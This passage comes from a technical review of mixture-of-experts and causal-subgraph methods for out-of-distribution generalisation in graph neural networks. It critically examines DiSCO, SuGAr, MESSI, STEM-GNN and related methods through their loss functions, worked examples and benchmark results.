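Another remedy is to learn which transformations leave a graph's label unchanged. Luo and colleagues' method, GraphAug, trains one network to estimate whether two graphs have the same label and a second to choose transformations that, by the first network's estimate, preserve the label. GraphAug raised accuracy on NCI1 to 81.6 per cent, slightly above the result without transformations. However, the first network learns only from training graphs, so its estimates may be wrong for molecules built on an unfamiliar scaffold. Sun and colleagues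 avoid transformations and instead use experts that each search for a different causal subgraph.

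## When different instances have different causal parts

Sun and colleagues designed their method, DiSCO, for data in which graphs of the same class have different causal subgraphs, such as molecules that stop HIV from replicating for different chemical reasons. Similarly, one film review may be positive because it contains "delightful" and another because it contains "never boring", where the link between the two words matters more than either word alone. Praise phrased as a negation may be rare in the training reviews but common in the test reviews.

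A single graph can also contain several causal parts. *Subgraph Aggregation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of aspirin, whose activity depends on both a carboxyl group and an ester group. A model has to find both groups in aspirin, but in the HIV molecules it only has to find whichever structure is present.

### Why one causal subgraph per class can fail

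CIGA trains a model to select similar subgraphs from all graphs with the same label. Ghasemi, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *PISA*, describe the loss that does this. For two graphs with the same label, it is

−log[ e^s / (e^s + Σ_k e^(s_k)) ],

where s is the similarity between their selected subgraphs, and each s_k is the similarity between the first subgraph and one from a graph with a different label. With a single such graph and s_1 = 0, the loss is 0.69 if s = 0 and 0.31 if s = 1.

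Two molecules that are active for different reasons start with a low s. The network can raise s by giving both causes the same vector, which is harmless, or by selecting a spurious feature that both molecules contain, such as a common scaffold.

A defender of invariance can reply that the class does have a single cause, "contains structure A or structure B". Suppose half of all molecules are active, and every active molecule contains exactly one of A and B. A is the cause in 90 per cent of active training molecules but 10 per cent of active test molecules. The table gives percentages.

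| Feature | Accuracy, training | Accuracy, test | Share active without the feature, training | Share active without the feature, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains A | 95 | 55 | 9 | 47 |
| Contains A or B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The reply is correct that an invariant rule exists. The feature "contains A or B" is invariant, whereas "contains A" is not, because the share of active molecules among those without A changes. A single extractor can return A from one molecule and B from another, so the rule does not need several networks.

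Finding the rule is harder. In a training set of 1,000 molecules, only 50 contain B. A model that recognises A gets 95 per cent right, and it may classify the other 50 by a spurious feature that is easier to learn than B. If every training environment has the same mix of A and B, comparing environments does not reveal the problem either, because the share of active molecules without A is 9 per cent in all of them. The richer rule also doesn't help with molecules that are active because of a structure absent from training. The case for several experts is therefore practical, since they may learn the rarer causes better than one model does.

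### Combining several subgraphs

SuGAr, the method of Liu, Li and colleagues, trains ten CIGA models together. Each uses copies of the training graphs with random edges removed, and a penalty applies when different models give high weights to the same edges. To classify a graph, the ensemble version of SuGAr averages the ten weights of each edge, keeps the edges with the highest averages and takes a vote of the ten classifiers on the resulting subgraph.

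The paper tests SuGAr on two kinds of artificial graph. The label is determined by one motif in SPMotif and by a combination of two motifs in SUMotif. The base graph is a spurious feature in both. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three strengths of the spurious correlation.

| Method | One motif | Two motifs |
|---|---|---|
| CIGA | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Plain ensemble of ten CIGA models | 61.1 | 65.7 |
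| SuGAr, ensemble version | 84.5 | 84.5 |

SuGAr improved on CIGA by 29 points with two motifs and by 24 points with one, so most of its advantage does not depend on having several causes. The plain ensemble, by contrast, raised accuracy by about 10 points with two motifs and by less than one point with one, which suggests that independently trained models find different causal parts when there are several.

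SuGAr combines its models in the same way for every graph. PISA freezes the trained models and trains a small network to combine their predictions, so how much each model counts can differ from graph to graph. Ghasemi and colleagues report an average of 83.4 per cent for PISA on the six artificial tests and 80.4 for SuGAr. However, nearly all their SuGAr scores are for the version that takes less compute, which averages the models' internal weights into a single network. The original SuGAr paper reports 84.3 per cent for the ensemble version, slightly more than PISA.

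### DiSCO's experts

DiSCO normally has eight experts. A shared GNN first computes a vector for every node. Each expert then uses its own small network to score each edge from the vectors of its two end nodes. During training, DiSCO adds random noise to the score and keeps the edge if the result is above a threshold. The remaining edges form the expert's candidate for the causal subgraph, and nodes without edges drop out. The expert's own GNN and classifier predict the label from this subgraph, and the model's output is the average of the experts' class scores, weighted by the gate.

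The classification loss is Σ_i π_i(x) · loss_i(x, y), where π_i(x) is the weight of expert i, so each expert learns mostly from the graphs where its weight is large.

A diversity penalty keeps the experts' masks different. Let v_i(e) be the probability with which expert i keeps edge e, and let m_i and d_i be the mean and standard deviation of these probabilities over the edges of one graph. The correlation between the masks of experts i and j is

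ρ_ij = average over edges e of [(v_i(e) − m_i)/d_i] · [(v_j(e) − m_j)/d_j].

The penalty for the pair is the amount by which |ρ_ij| exceeds a threshold, and DiSCO averages this over all pairs.

In a graph with four edges, for example, expert 1 might keep the edges with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and expert 2 with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Both means are 0.5, and the standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.32. The standardised values are (1, 1, −1, −1) for expert 1 and (1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26) for expert 2. Their products are 1.26, 0.63, 0.63 and 1.26, and the correlation is the mean of these products, 0.95. With a threshold of 0.2, the penalty is 0.75. The next table compares this mask for expert 2 with two others.

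| Expert 2's probabilities | Correlation with expert 1 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | −1 | 0.80 |

The last mask selects exactly the edges that expert 1 leaves out, yet it has the largest penalty because the penalty does not depend on the sign of the correlation. The penalty is therefore lowest for masks that overlap about as much as they would by chance, rather than for masks with nothing in common.

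Another problem is that DiSCO is motivated by variety between graphs, but its penalty compares masks within each graph. If a graph has only one causal part and two experts both find it exactly, their correlation is 1. Training then pushes at least one of them towards something else, which may be spurious. *DIVE* (2024), a related method, trains several models to choose different subgraphs. On Motif graphs with a concept shift, one of its two models found the motif and the other found the spurious base graph.

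Another penalty controls the size of the subgraphs. It is (share of edges kept − ρ)², where ρ is a preset keep rate. Sun and colleagues chose ρ separately for each data set, using 0.55 for Twitter and for the Motif test with new base graphs, and 0.2 for SST2. SST2 training sentences have at most seven words, and a grammatical tree of seven words has six links, so an expert with a keep rate of 0.2 retains about one link.

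### DiSCO's gate

For each expert, the gate receives ten numbers instead of the graph's structure, including the expert's confidence, its disagreement with the other experts, the stability of its prediction under slight changes to the graph, and the numbers of nodes and edges.

The gate is trained to match a target distribution that gives more weight to experts with lower losses. In its simplest form, the target is the softmax of the negative losses. If three experts assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to the true label, the target weights at a temperature of 1 are 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13, in proportion to those probabilities. The target can be computed only in training because it requires the true label. DiSCO's gate learns to predict which expert will do well, whereas GraphMETRO's learns to identify how a graph has changed.

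Two more terms shape the weights. The sparsity term penalises spreading the weight over many experts for one graph, and the balance term penalises unequal use of the experts over a batch of graphs. With two graphs and two experts, giving each graph its own expert satisfies both terms. Weighting the experts equally for both graphs satisfies only the balance term, and sending both graphs to the same expert satisfies only the sparsity term. Such terms are useful because, as Deng, Wang and colleagues found in *Discriminative Mixture-of-Experts on Graphs with Reliable Expert Fusion*, graph experts tend to become very similar and the gate tends to rely on only a few of them. DiSCO also gives all experts equal weights for the first ten rounds of training, so that each learns something before the gate sets the weights.

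The balance term is poorly suited to causes of unequal frequency. If 90 per cent of active molecules contain structure A, an expert for A should handle most of them, but the balance term shifts some of the weight to other experts. This effect may be mild, because the total loss multiplies the gate losses by only 0.1.

Sun and colleagues state that DiSCO needs no environment labels, but their appendix lists the outputs of an environment classifier among the gate's inputs and does not explain how they trained that classifier.

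### Results on the GOOD tests

Sun and colleagues compared DiSCO with 15 other methods on six tests with covariate shifts. The table gives ranking scores for HIV and accuracies in per cent for the rest.

| Test | ERM | GALA | LECI | DiSCO, one expert | DiSCO, eight experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, new scaffolds | 69.89 | 74.51 | 74.28 | 67.13 | 71.55 |
| HIV, new sizes | 58.12 | 64.89 | 65.76 | 63.48 | 66.98 |
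| Twitter | 58.56 | 60.79 | 59.90 | 58.68 | 61.13 |
| SST2 | 80.23 | 82.42 | 83.27 | 81.11 | 83.73 |
| Motif, new base graphs | 64.32 | 79.11 | 85.74 | 89.30 | 92.80 |
| Motif, new sizes | 54.29 | 72.13 | 71.92 | 65.31 | 75.52 |
| Average | 64.24 | 72.31 | 73.48 | 70.84 | 75.29 |

With eight experts, DiSCO had the highest score on five of the six tests. It came fourth on HIV with new scaffolds, behind GALA, LECI and CORAL. CORAL is an older method that makes the statistics of learned features similar across environments. On Twitter and SST2, DiSCO's lead over the next best method was smaller than the standard deviation of its own scores.

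Without the Motif test with new base graphs, DiSCO's average lead over LECI falls from 1.8 to 0.8 points. In that test, every class has exactly one causal motif. Only the base graphs change in the benchmark, although the appendix describes the split as a change of motifs, which would test unfamiliar causes. According to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift*, the training graphs have wheels, trees and ladders as base graphs and the test graphs have paths. DiSCO's best result therefore shows that it can ignore an unfamiliar background, but is little evidence of how it handles classes with several causes.

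The same is true of CFP-Motif, a synthetic dataset from *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Its three variants differ in how the base graph is related to the label during training. Each variant's test set uses new base graphs and contains only 300 graphs. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Variant | Relation of the base graph to the label | ERM | LECI | DiSCO |
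|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | none | 57.56 | 83.20 | 90.83 |
| FIIF (fully informative invariant features) | only through the motif | 37.22 | 77.73 | 84.17 |
| PIIF (partially informative invariant features) | carries information beyond the motif | 62.45 | 69.40 | 77.19 |

DiSCO led by about seven points in each variant, although on PIIF the standard deviations are 6.0 points for DiSCO and 7.5 for LECI. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to DiSCO having no losses that assume one particular causal diagram. But the impossibility results for pooled data apply to DiSCO too, so something else must guide it towards the motif. The keep rate is a likely source of this guidance, and so is the way Sun and colleagues chose it on GOOD, using accuracy on validation data that had its own shift.

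### The extractor and the mixture

With a single expert, DiSCO has no masks to compare and no experts to choose between, so it becomes ordinary training with an edge mask and a keep-rate penalty. This model averaged 70.84, higher than any of the causal subgraph methods in the comparison except LECI, and it beat LECI too on Motif with new base graphs. It can be compared with ERM to measure the effect of the extractor, and with the eight-expert version to measure the effect of the mixture.

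| Tests | Gain from the extractor | Gain from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Two Motif tests | 18.0 | 6.9 |
| Four tests on real data | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| All six | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Most of the gain on Motif comes from the extractor, while most of the smaller gain on real data comes from the mixture. This is what one would expect if real classes have several causes and Motif classes have one. The Motif figures are uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the single expert's score with new base graphs as 83.9 per cent instead of 89.3. With the lower figure, the extractor adds 15.3 points and the mixture adds 9.6 on the two Motif tests.

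But the mixture's gain may have other causes. Eight experts have far more parameters than one (21.5 million against 3.3 million on SST2), and averaging several models often helps even if they all learn the same thing. When Sun and colleagues weighted all experts equally, accuracy was 59.92 per cent on Twitter and 82.72 per cent on SST2, so the mixture kept about half of its gain on Twitter and three fifths of its gain on SST2 without the gate's choices. Using only the expert with the largest gate weight gave 56.36 and 79.36 per cent, which is worse than ERM. If each sentence had one right expert and the gate usually found it, this version should have done well.

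Sun and colleagues also removed each of the added losses in turn.

| Version | HIV, scaffolds | HIV, sizes | Twitter | SST2 | Motif, base graphs | Motif, sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 71.55 | 66.98 | 61.13 | 83.73 | 92.80 | 75.52 |
| No diversity penalty | 65.95 | 65.23 | 60.10 | 82.20 | 91.13 | 70.07 |
| No gate loss | 68.56 | 61.91 | 59.92 | 81.97 | 89.60 | 74.36 |
| No keep-rate penalty | 68.55 | 64.79 | 60.60 | 83.46 | 67.48 | 73.75 |

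The keep-rate penalty accounts for nearly all of the gain over ERM on Motif with new base graphs. The exact keep rate matters much less than having the penalty, since changing it by 0.1 or 0.2 lowered accuracy there by at most three points. The diversity penalty had its largest effect on HIV with new scaffolds, where different chemical causes are most plausible. This only weakly supports the idea behind DiSCO, because the full model did not do especially well on this test.

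The HIV scores also depend on measures against class imbalance, which GALA uses as well. Sun and colleagues report that without them the scores fall to 70.65 for new scaffolds and 65.35 for new sizes. They report the same scores for four experts, so one of the pairs may be a copying error. If the scores without these measures are correct, DiSCO without them is slightly behind LECI on both HIV tests.

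### Whether the masks match real causes

All the direct evidence about DiSCO's masks comes from Motif, where the true cause is known. For three training graphs with a house motif, Sun and colleagues drew the subgraphs chosen by a model with four experts. In each graph, only one or two experts recovered the house.

They also measured how much weight each of eight experts had on test graphs with each motif. The model relied on a different group of four or five experts for each motif. An expert's weight and its accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across the 24 pairs of motif and expert.

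This correlation has a simpler explanation than specialisation in causal subgraphs. In Motif, each class corresponds to exactly one motif. An expert that predicted "house" for every graph would be right on all houses and wrong on everything else. A gate that gave this expert a large weight on houses would produce the same correlation, even if the expert's mask never contained a house. A test that could separate the two explanations would need at least two known motifs per class, in different proportions in training and test. None of the paper's tests has this design.

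For real data, Sun and colleagues did not compare the masks with known causes. One could check whether the masks on HIV molecules contain chemical groups that are known to inhibit the virus, or whether the masks on reviews keep the link between "never" and "boring". They did measure the difference in loss between the best expert and the next best, which the diversity penalty increased from 0.13 to 0.19 on Twitter. So the penalty makes the experts' predictions differ more, but an expert with a useless mask would also differ from the rest.

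Good predictions from a small subgraph do not prove that the subgraph is the cause. An expert's final GNN receives only the edges that remain, but the extractor computes its mask from the whole graph. The extractor could therefore encode the label in its choice of edges, for instance by keeping one part of the scaffold for active molecules and another part for inactive ones. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) examined earlier networks that output a subgraph as the explanation for their prediction, and found that the faithfulness of these explanations depends heavily on the data set.

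### Invariance within subsets of domains

Research on images has similarly relaxed universal invariance, but between groups of environments (called domains in this literature). Colour may help a model recognise animals in photographs and paintings but not in pencil sketches, so a representation that has to be invariant across all three cannot make full use of it. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proposes MESSI, a method that requires invariance only within subsets of domains.

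They prove that the label information in an exactly invariant representation can't increase as more domains join the training data. Losing this information is harmful only if it would have been useful in the new domain, so the result alone is not an objection to invariance. On Colored MNIST, for example, the aim is to lose the information in colour. The reply about "A or B" is also weaker in this setting, because Nguyen and colleagues allow P(Y|X) to differ between subsets. No single rule based on the same features is then correct everywhere, unless the image also shows which subset it belongs to.

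MESSI has six experts and a gate that sees only the image, so two photographs can have different weights. Its losses for sparsity, balance and diversity resemble DiSCO's. The new part is an alignment loss, which makes an expert's features for one class similar in two domains. For expert m, class c and domains i and j, this loss has the weight

σ(4r_i) · σ(4r_j),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and r_i is the average gate weight of expert m on images of class c in domain i. If the expert handles all dogs in both photographs and paintings, the weight is 0.96. If it handles all dogs in photographs but none in sketches, the weight is 0.49, and if it handles none in either, it is still 0.25. The alignment is therefore stronger where an expert is active, but it never stops completely. Training needs domain labels, although prediction does not.

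On four image benchmarks, MESSI averaged 66.2 per cent, compared with 64.2 for GMoE, an earlier mixture of experts, and 61.9 for ERM with the same type of network. A version of MESSI that uses a different measure of similarity and needs less computation averaged 64.3, barely more than GMoE. On photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, MESSI scored 33.2 and GMoE 26.7 on a measure that weights all species equally. MESSI also led at the training locations, by 51.1 to 47.3, so part of its advantage at new locations is unrelated to the shift.

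In a further experiment on rotated and coloured digits, Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of training domains from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of images fixed. MESSI's accuracy peaked at 75.3 per cent, close to the maximum achievable from shape when a quarter of the labels are wrong, and fell to 73.5 with 17 domains. CORAL, which aligns all domains, fell from 72.0 to 69.4 with a weak penalty and from 67.7 to 59.8 with a very strong one. The experiment did not test a mixture of experts without alignment, so it is unclear whether MESSI's advantage came from the subsets or the experts.

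Nguyen and colleagues did include such controls on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

| Version | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Experts with the classification loss only | 89.1 |
| Alignment across all domains | 87.1 |
| Alignment on randomly chosen pairs | 87.0 |
| Alignment weighted by the gate, without sparsity and balance terms | 89.0 |
| Full MESSI | 90.9 |
| Full MESSI without alignment | 86.9 |

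Removing alignment from the full method lowers accuracy by 4.0 points, but the full method is only 1.8 points better than a plain mixture of experts. Alignment weighted by the gate improves on the plain mixture only when the sparsity and balance terms are added, and those terms seem to reduce accuracy when there is no alignment.

The paper's measurements also cast doubt on whether the experts divide the domains into subsets. On PACS, the six experts' average shares of the gate weight had a standard deviation of 0.36, where zero would mean equal shares and about 0.4 would mean that one expert had all the weight. One expert must therefore have had roughly 90 per cent or more. The distribution of weights for a given class was also almost the same in every domain. If one expert handles nearly all images from all domains, the alignment loss applies to that expert across all domains, which is close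 to the universal invariance that MESSI is meant to relax. MESSI's lead of 3.8 points over alignment across all domains would then need a different explanation.

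## Choosing the right expert under an unfamiliar shift

A mixture of experts can fail on an input because no expert suits it (a failure of coverage), or because a suitable expert exists but the gate gives the weight to others (a failure of selection). Selection is a particular worry under distribution shift because the gate learns from the same training data as the experts. Suppose that at the three training universities, pages with few links were nearly always the result of an incomplete crawl, so the gate learned to send such pages to an expert for missing links. If pages at the fourth university simply have fewer links, the gate will send them to the wrong expert, probably with high confidence.

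### How much weight the best expert needs

The theory behind DiSCO starts from the loss gap, which Sun and colleagues define as the difference between the lowest and second-lowest expert loss on an instance. If Δ is the gap and π is the weight of the best expert, then

Σ_i π_i · loss_i ≥ loss_best + (1 − π) · Δ.

If three experts have losses of 0.2, 1.2 and 1.5, the gap between the best two is 1.0. Keeping the weighted average of the losses within 0.1 of the best expert's loss requires a weight of at least 0.9 on that expert. A weight of exactly 0.9 is enough only if the remaining 0.1 all goes to the second expert. If it all goes to the third, the average is 0.33.

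Sun and colleagues conclude that when the experts differ, the gate should be sparse, concentrating its weight on a few of them. But the inequality applies to the average of the experts' losses, whereas DiSCO averages their class scores and computes a single loss from the result. That loss is never higher than the average of the losses, and it can be lower than every expert's loss. Here is an example with three classes, where the first is correct.

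| | Score, class 1 | Score, class 2 | Score, class 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Expert 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.35 |
| Equal average | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 |

Although the gap is 0.59, equal weights do better than expert 1 alone because the two experts favour different wrong classes, so their errors partly cancel. DiSCO's results are consistent with this. Using only the two experts with the largest gate weights gave 59.11 per cent on Twitter and 82.13 per cent on SST2, slightly less than weighting all eight equally.

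Predicting the correct label can require even less weight on the best expert. Suppose the best expert scores the true class at least m above every other class, and every other expert scores the true class within γ of its own highest-scoring class. Sun and colleagues prove that any weight above γ/(m + γ) on the best expert then guarantees the correct label. With m = 2 and γ = 1, any weight above one third is enough.

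### The bound on test risk

For a given test environment, let i* be an expert that does well there on average. Sun and colleagues prove that

risk of the mixture ≤ oracle risk + coverage error + average of (1 − π_i*(x)) · Γ(x, y).

The oracle risk is the risk of the best possible predictor for that environment, and the coverage error is how much the risk of expert i* exceeds it. The last term is the selection penalty, where Γ is the largest amount by which another expert's loss exceeds that of i*. If three experts have losses of 0.2, 1.2 and 1.5 on every instance, then Γ is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. With an oracle risk of 0.15, a coverage error of 0.05 and a weight of 0.9 on the best expert, the bound is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.33.

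The theorem has two stated assumptions. The first is that every test environment has an expert within the coverage error of the oracle. The theorem puts no limit on that error, so this assumption rules out almost nothing, and the proof does not show that experts with different masks make the error small. The second, which the proof never uses, is that on most inputs the best expert leads by a fixed margin and matches the environment's causal mechanism.

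Sparsity alone doesn't reduce the selection penalty either. A gate that puts all its weight on a wrong expert has the full penalty of Γ, while equal weights on eight experts give a penalty of 0.875 · Γ.

A more basic problem is that i* depends only on the environment, although DiSCO is meant to handle molecules from the same environment that are active for different reasons. Suppose that molecules with structure A and molecules with structure B are equally common. Expert A has a loss of 0.1 on the first kind and 2.1 on the second, expert B has the reverse, and a third expert has a loss of 2.1 on both. A gate that always selects the right expert achieves the oracle risk of 0.1, while a gate that always selects expert A has a risk of 1.1. With i* = A, the bound is 1.1 for both gates, so it provides no reason to choose an expert separately for each molecule.

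The same proof works if i* is instead the best expert on each instance. The oracle risk and coverage error then become a single term, the average of the lowest loss on each instance, and the bound is 0.1 for the first gate and 1.1 for the second. But the best expert may now depend on the label, which the gate isn't given. For example, if one expert predicts that every molecule is active and another predicts that every molecule is inactive, their coverage is perfect, but choosing between them is the original classification problem.

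### The measured loss gaps

Sun and colleagues measured how the diversity penalty affected the loss gap on two data sets besides Twitter. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Data set | Gap without the penalty | Gap with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.13 ± 0.004 | 0.19 ± 0.011 |
| SST2 | 0.07 ± 0.19 | 0.22 ± 0.12 |
| Motif, new base graphs | 0.076 ± 0.024 | 0.12 ± 0.035 |

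The increase is clear on Twitter. On SST2 it looks larger, but the standard deviations are larger too. If they come from five runs each, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.2.

The gaps are also small. With a gap of 0.19, the inequality requires a weight of only 0.47 on the best expert to stay within 0.1 of its loss, compared with 0.9 in the example. The gap per graph may be even smaller, because the paper describes the measurement as the total gap in each batch of graphs. If "total" means a sum, the average gap per graph on Twitter is below 0.006 with a batch size of 32, the smallest that Sun and colleagues tried.

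The theory requires that most individual graphs show a gap and that the best expert be the one that found the causal subgraph. A larger average gap is not enough, since a few graphs with large gaps could produce it. The measurements also don't involve the gate.

### Fixed rules and routing drift

A gate that selects experts well on clean data may still weight them differently when the input changes slightly. Guo, Spitzel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing GNNs with Tokenized Mixture of Experts*, study this problem for GNNs that receive no updates after deployment. These models should fit clean data, generalise under distribution shifts, and give stable outputs when some features or edges are missing.

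They first argue that a single fixed rule may be unable to do all three. They split the node features into a smooth part X_L, roughly the average over the neighbourhood, and a remainder X_H, roughly each node's difference from that average. The model is

f = h(X_L + η · X_H),

with the same η for every node. The differences may be mostly noise in a homophilic graph and the most useful signal in a heterophilic one. If a perturbation changes X_H by at most ρ, and h magnifies changes by a factor of at most L, the output changes by at most L · η · ρ. Keeping this below ε limits η to ε/(L · ρ). With L = 2, ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the limit is 0.3. If fitting the training data takes an η of 0.4, no model of this form meets both requirements. If 0.2 is enough, a suitable model may exist, but it will do badly in a test environment that needs 0.8.

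Guo and colleagues state that the theorem covers only this family of models. An ordinary network could weight the differences separately for each node without any experts. The proof also has a small gap. Its conclusion that the worst test risk stays above zero rests on a lower bound that is positive at η = 0, but that bound could reach zero before η reaches its maximum.

Letting η vary does ease the conflict. Suppose a fifth of the nodes need η = 1 and the rest need η = 0. The average change in output is then at most 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, which is within the limit of 0.3, as long as the perturbation leaves each node's η alone. In a mixture of experts it may not, and Guo and colleagues call the resulting change in the gate's weights routing drift. They prove that

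change in output ≤ change with the weights held fixed + (sensitivity to the weights) × (change in the weights),

where each change is the largest that an allowed perturbation can cause, averaged over inputs.

For example, suppose two experts output 1 and −1 for a node, and the gate weights them 0.8 and 0.2, so the combined output is 0.6. A perturbation lowers the first expert's output to 0.9. With the old weights, the combined output would be 0.52. But if the perturbation also changes both weights to 0.5, the combined output becomes −0.05, and the predicted class may flip even though neither expert's output changed sign.

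The sensitivity term is largest when the experts disagree, since shifting weight between identical experts has no effect. A more varied set of experts is more likely to include one that suits an unfamiliar input, but it also makes the gate's mistakes more harmful. DiSCO's bound contains the same tradeoff between coverage and stability, since a larger Γ makes misplaced weight more harmful.

Guo and colleagues also have a bound for selection. It limits the risk in the worst test environment to

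coverage risk + (largest possible loss) × (largest share of inputs sent to an expert other than the environment's best).

This bound fails on the molecules more strangely than DiSCO's does, because it is higher for the perfect gate than for the gate that always selects expert A. The gate that always selects A has a bound of 1.1. The perfect gate has a true risk of only 0.1, but it sends half of the molecules to an expert other than A, so its bound is 1.1 + 2.1 × 0.5 = 2.15. The bound also assumes that the gate picks one expert, whereas Guo and colleagues' model mixes all of them.

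### Experts, a codebook and a damped output

That model, STEM-GNN, has three main parts:

- **Experts.** The last layer of a two-layer GNN contains three experts, and a gate consisting of a single linear layer weights them for each node.
- **Codebook.** The model replaces each node's vector with the nearest entry, or token, from a list of vectors. It learns the list in pretraining and keeps it fixed afterwards.
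- **Damped output layer.** A linear layer predicts the label from the token, with a penalty on its squared weights that limits how strongly it magnifies changes.

The codebook can keep a node's token unchanged under small amounts of routing drift. A node's margin is the distance from its vector to the second-nearest entry minus the distance to the nearest. Guo and colleagues prove that the token stays the same if the vector moves by less than half the margin. For example, if the entries are the numbers 0 and 10 and a node has the value 3, the distances are 3 and 7. The margin is therefore 4, and any move of less than 2 leaves the token unchanged. If drift moves the value to 4.5, the output layer still receives 0.

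If the value moves to 5.5, however, the nearest entry is 10, so a change of 2.5 becomes a change of 10. If the output layer damps changes, multiplying them by at most 0.2, its output changes by at most 2.

The result covers drift in both the gate and the experts, because both affect the output layer only through the node's vector. It does not cover whether the token was right in the first place. A distribution shift that moves a whole group of nodes across a boundary will give them all new tokens, however wide the margins were in training.

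Under a mild perturbation, 6.2 per cent of tokens switched experts on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, where the mean margin was 0.62. On PubMed, where the mean margin was 0.29, 15.4 per cent switched. The lower switching rate at the larger mean margin is consistent with the lemma, though Guo and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the smallest margin, not the mean.

They also checked whether the gate's choice of expert depends on the type of node. On WikiCS, one expert had the largest weight on 62 per cent of nodes whose features differed from their neighbours', and on 46 per cent of nodes whose features were similar. For another expert, the figures were 25 and 43 per cent. The gate's choice therefore varies with the neighbourhood, but these figures do not show that its choices are the best.

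Removing each part in turn helps show which parts matter. The last three columns are averages over Cora, PubMed and WikiCS. The shifted nodes are those whose features least resemble their neighbours'. They are divided into three groups, and the score is the accuracy on the worst group. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Clean data, eight data sets | Clean data, three data sets | Worst shifted group | Masked features |
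|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 80.79 | 87.67 | 80.75 | 85.35 |
| No experts | 80.01 | 87.03 | 79.78 | 84.25 |
| No codebook | 79.22 | 86.93 | 79.80 | 84.55 |
| No damping | 79.62 | 87.49 | 79.94 | 84.43 |

On clean data, removing the experts lowers accuracy by 0.78 points, less than removing the damping (1.17) or the codebook (1.57). On the worst shifted group, the drops are nearly equal: 0.97 for the experts, 0.95 for the codebook and 0.81 for the damping. The experts are therefore relatively more useful under shift, as the theory suggests, but they are not the main source of the model's accuracy. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs on a single data set.

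The experiment does not include a version that weights the three experts equally. Without that comparison, removing the experts may have lowered the result by a point because it removed the selection among them, or simply because it made the model smaller.

In another test, removing both the codebook and the damping lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on Cora and 0.2 on PubMed when half of the features were masked, and by 2.3 and 2.7 points when 60 per cent were masked. The two parts thus helped more under the heavier masking, where the lemma about small movements is less likely to apply. But on FB15K-237, a knowledge graph with 237 types of relation, the codebook lowered accuracy from 92.4 to 90.3 per cent, probably because a limited set of tokens blurs distinctions between so many classes.

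### Gates with a memory

In a graph that changes over time, the best expert for a node may differ from one year to the next. *Adaptive Mixture of Disentangled Experts for Dynamic Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaMix, whose gate uses a node's history as well as its present state. Its experts are GNNs with different architectures, and each has a prototype, a learned vector that represents one kind of change.

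The formulas appear in Papernotes' *Adaptive Mixture of Disentangled Experts for Dynamic Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a machine-written summary of the paper. At each time step, the method works as follows:

1. A small GNN combines the node's current features and neighbourhood with a stored memory vector to produce a routing vector r.
2. The gate scores expert k by r · p_k / ‖p_k‖, where p_k is the expert's prototype, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights.
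3. The weighted output of the experts updates the memory for the next step.

For example, if r is (2, 1, 0) and two experts have prototypes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), their scores are 2 and 1 and their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A training penalty keeps the prototypes pointing in different directions.

History can help when a shift continues a trend, such as researchers gaining more co-authors each year, but it helps less when the change is new. If an unfamiliar shift turns r into (2, 1, 9), the node resembles neither prototype, yet the weights are still 0.73 and 0.27. Like GraphMETRO's gate, this gate cannot indicate that none of its experts fits.

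AdaMix also uses the gate's weights in training. Like EvoGOOD, it replaces the variable part of a node's representation and penalises differences in the resulting losses. It takes the replacements only from nodes with a different top expert, assuming that these nodes come from a different distribution. If the gate assigns the wrong weights to the experts, the error carries over into this step.

On Yelp, a network of business reviews, AdaMix had a reported score of 82.65, compared with 78.65 for SILD, which uses a fixed architecture. Replacing SILD's architecture with one of AdaMix's experts raised its score to 81.55, so a single well-chosen architecture gave most of the gain. The evidence for switching between experts is stronger on Aminer, where that same architecture scored 23.68 in the last test year and AdaMix scored 46.50.

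According to Papernotes, removing the memory significantly reduced accuracy, and replacing the prototypes with a simple linear gate made the results worse and less stable. Choosing the replacements at random did less damage. The parts that inform the gate seem to matter more than the use of its weights in training.

### Training the gate after the experts

DiSCO, STEM-GNN and AdaMix all train the gate alongside the experts. Deng, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Scope Experts at Test*, argue for training the gate after the experts. Their method, Moscat, combines GNNs of different depths, from a network that ignores the links to one that uses information from distant neighbours.

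One reason is that joint training lets information leak between experts. A shallow expert should use only nearby nodes, but if the training signal passes through a shared gate, errors that depend on distant nodes also change the shallow expert. Deng and colleagues report that shallow experts then overfit to noise from the wider neighbourhood.

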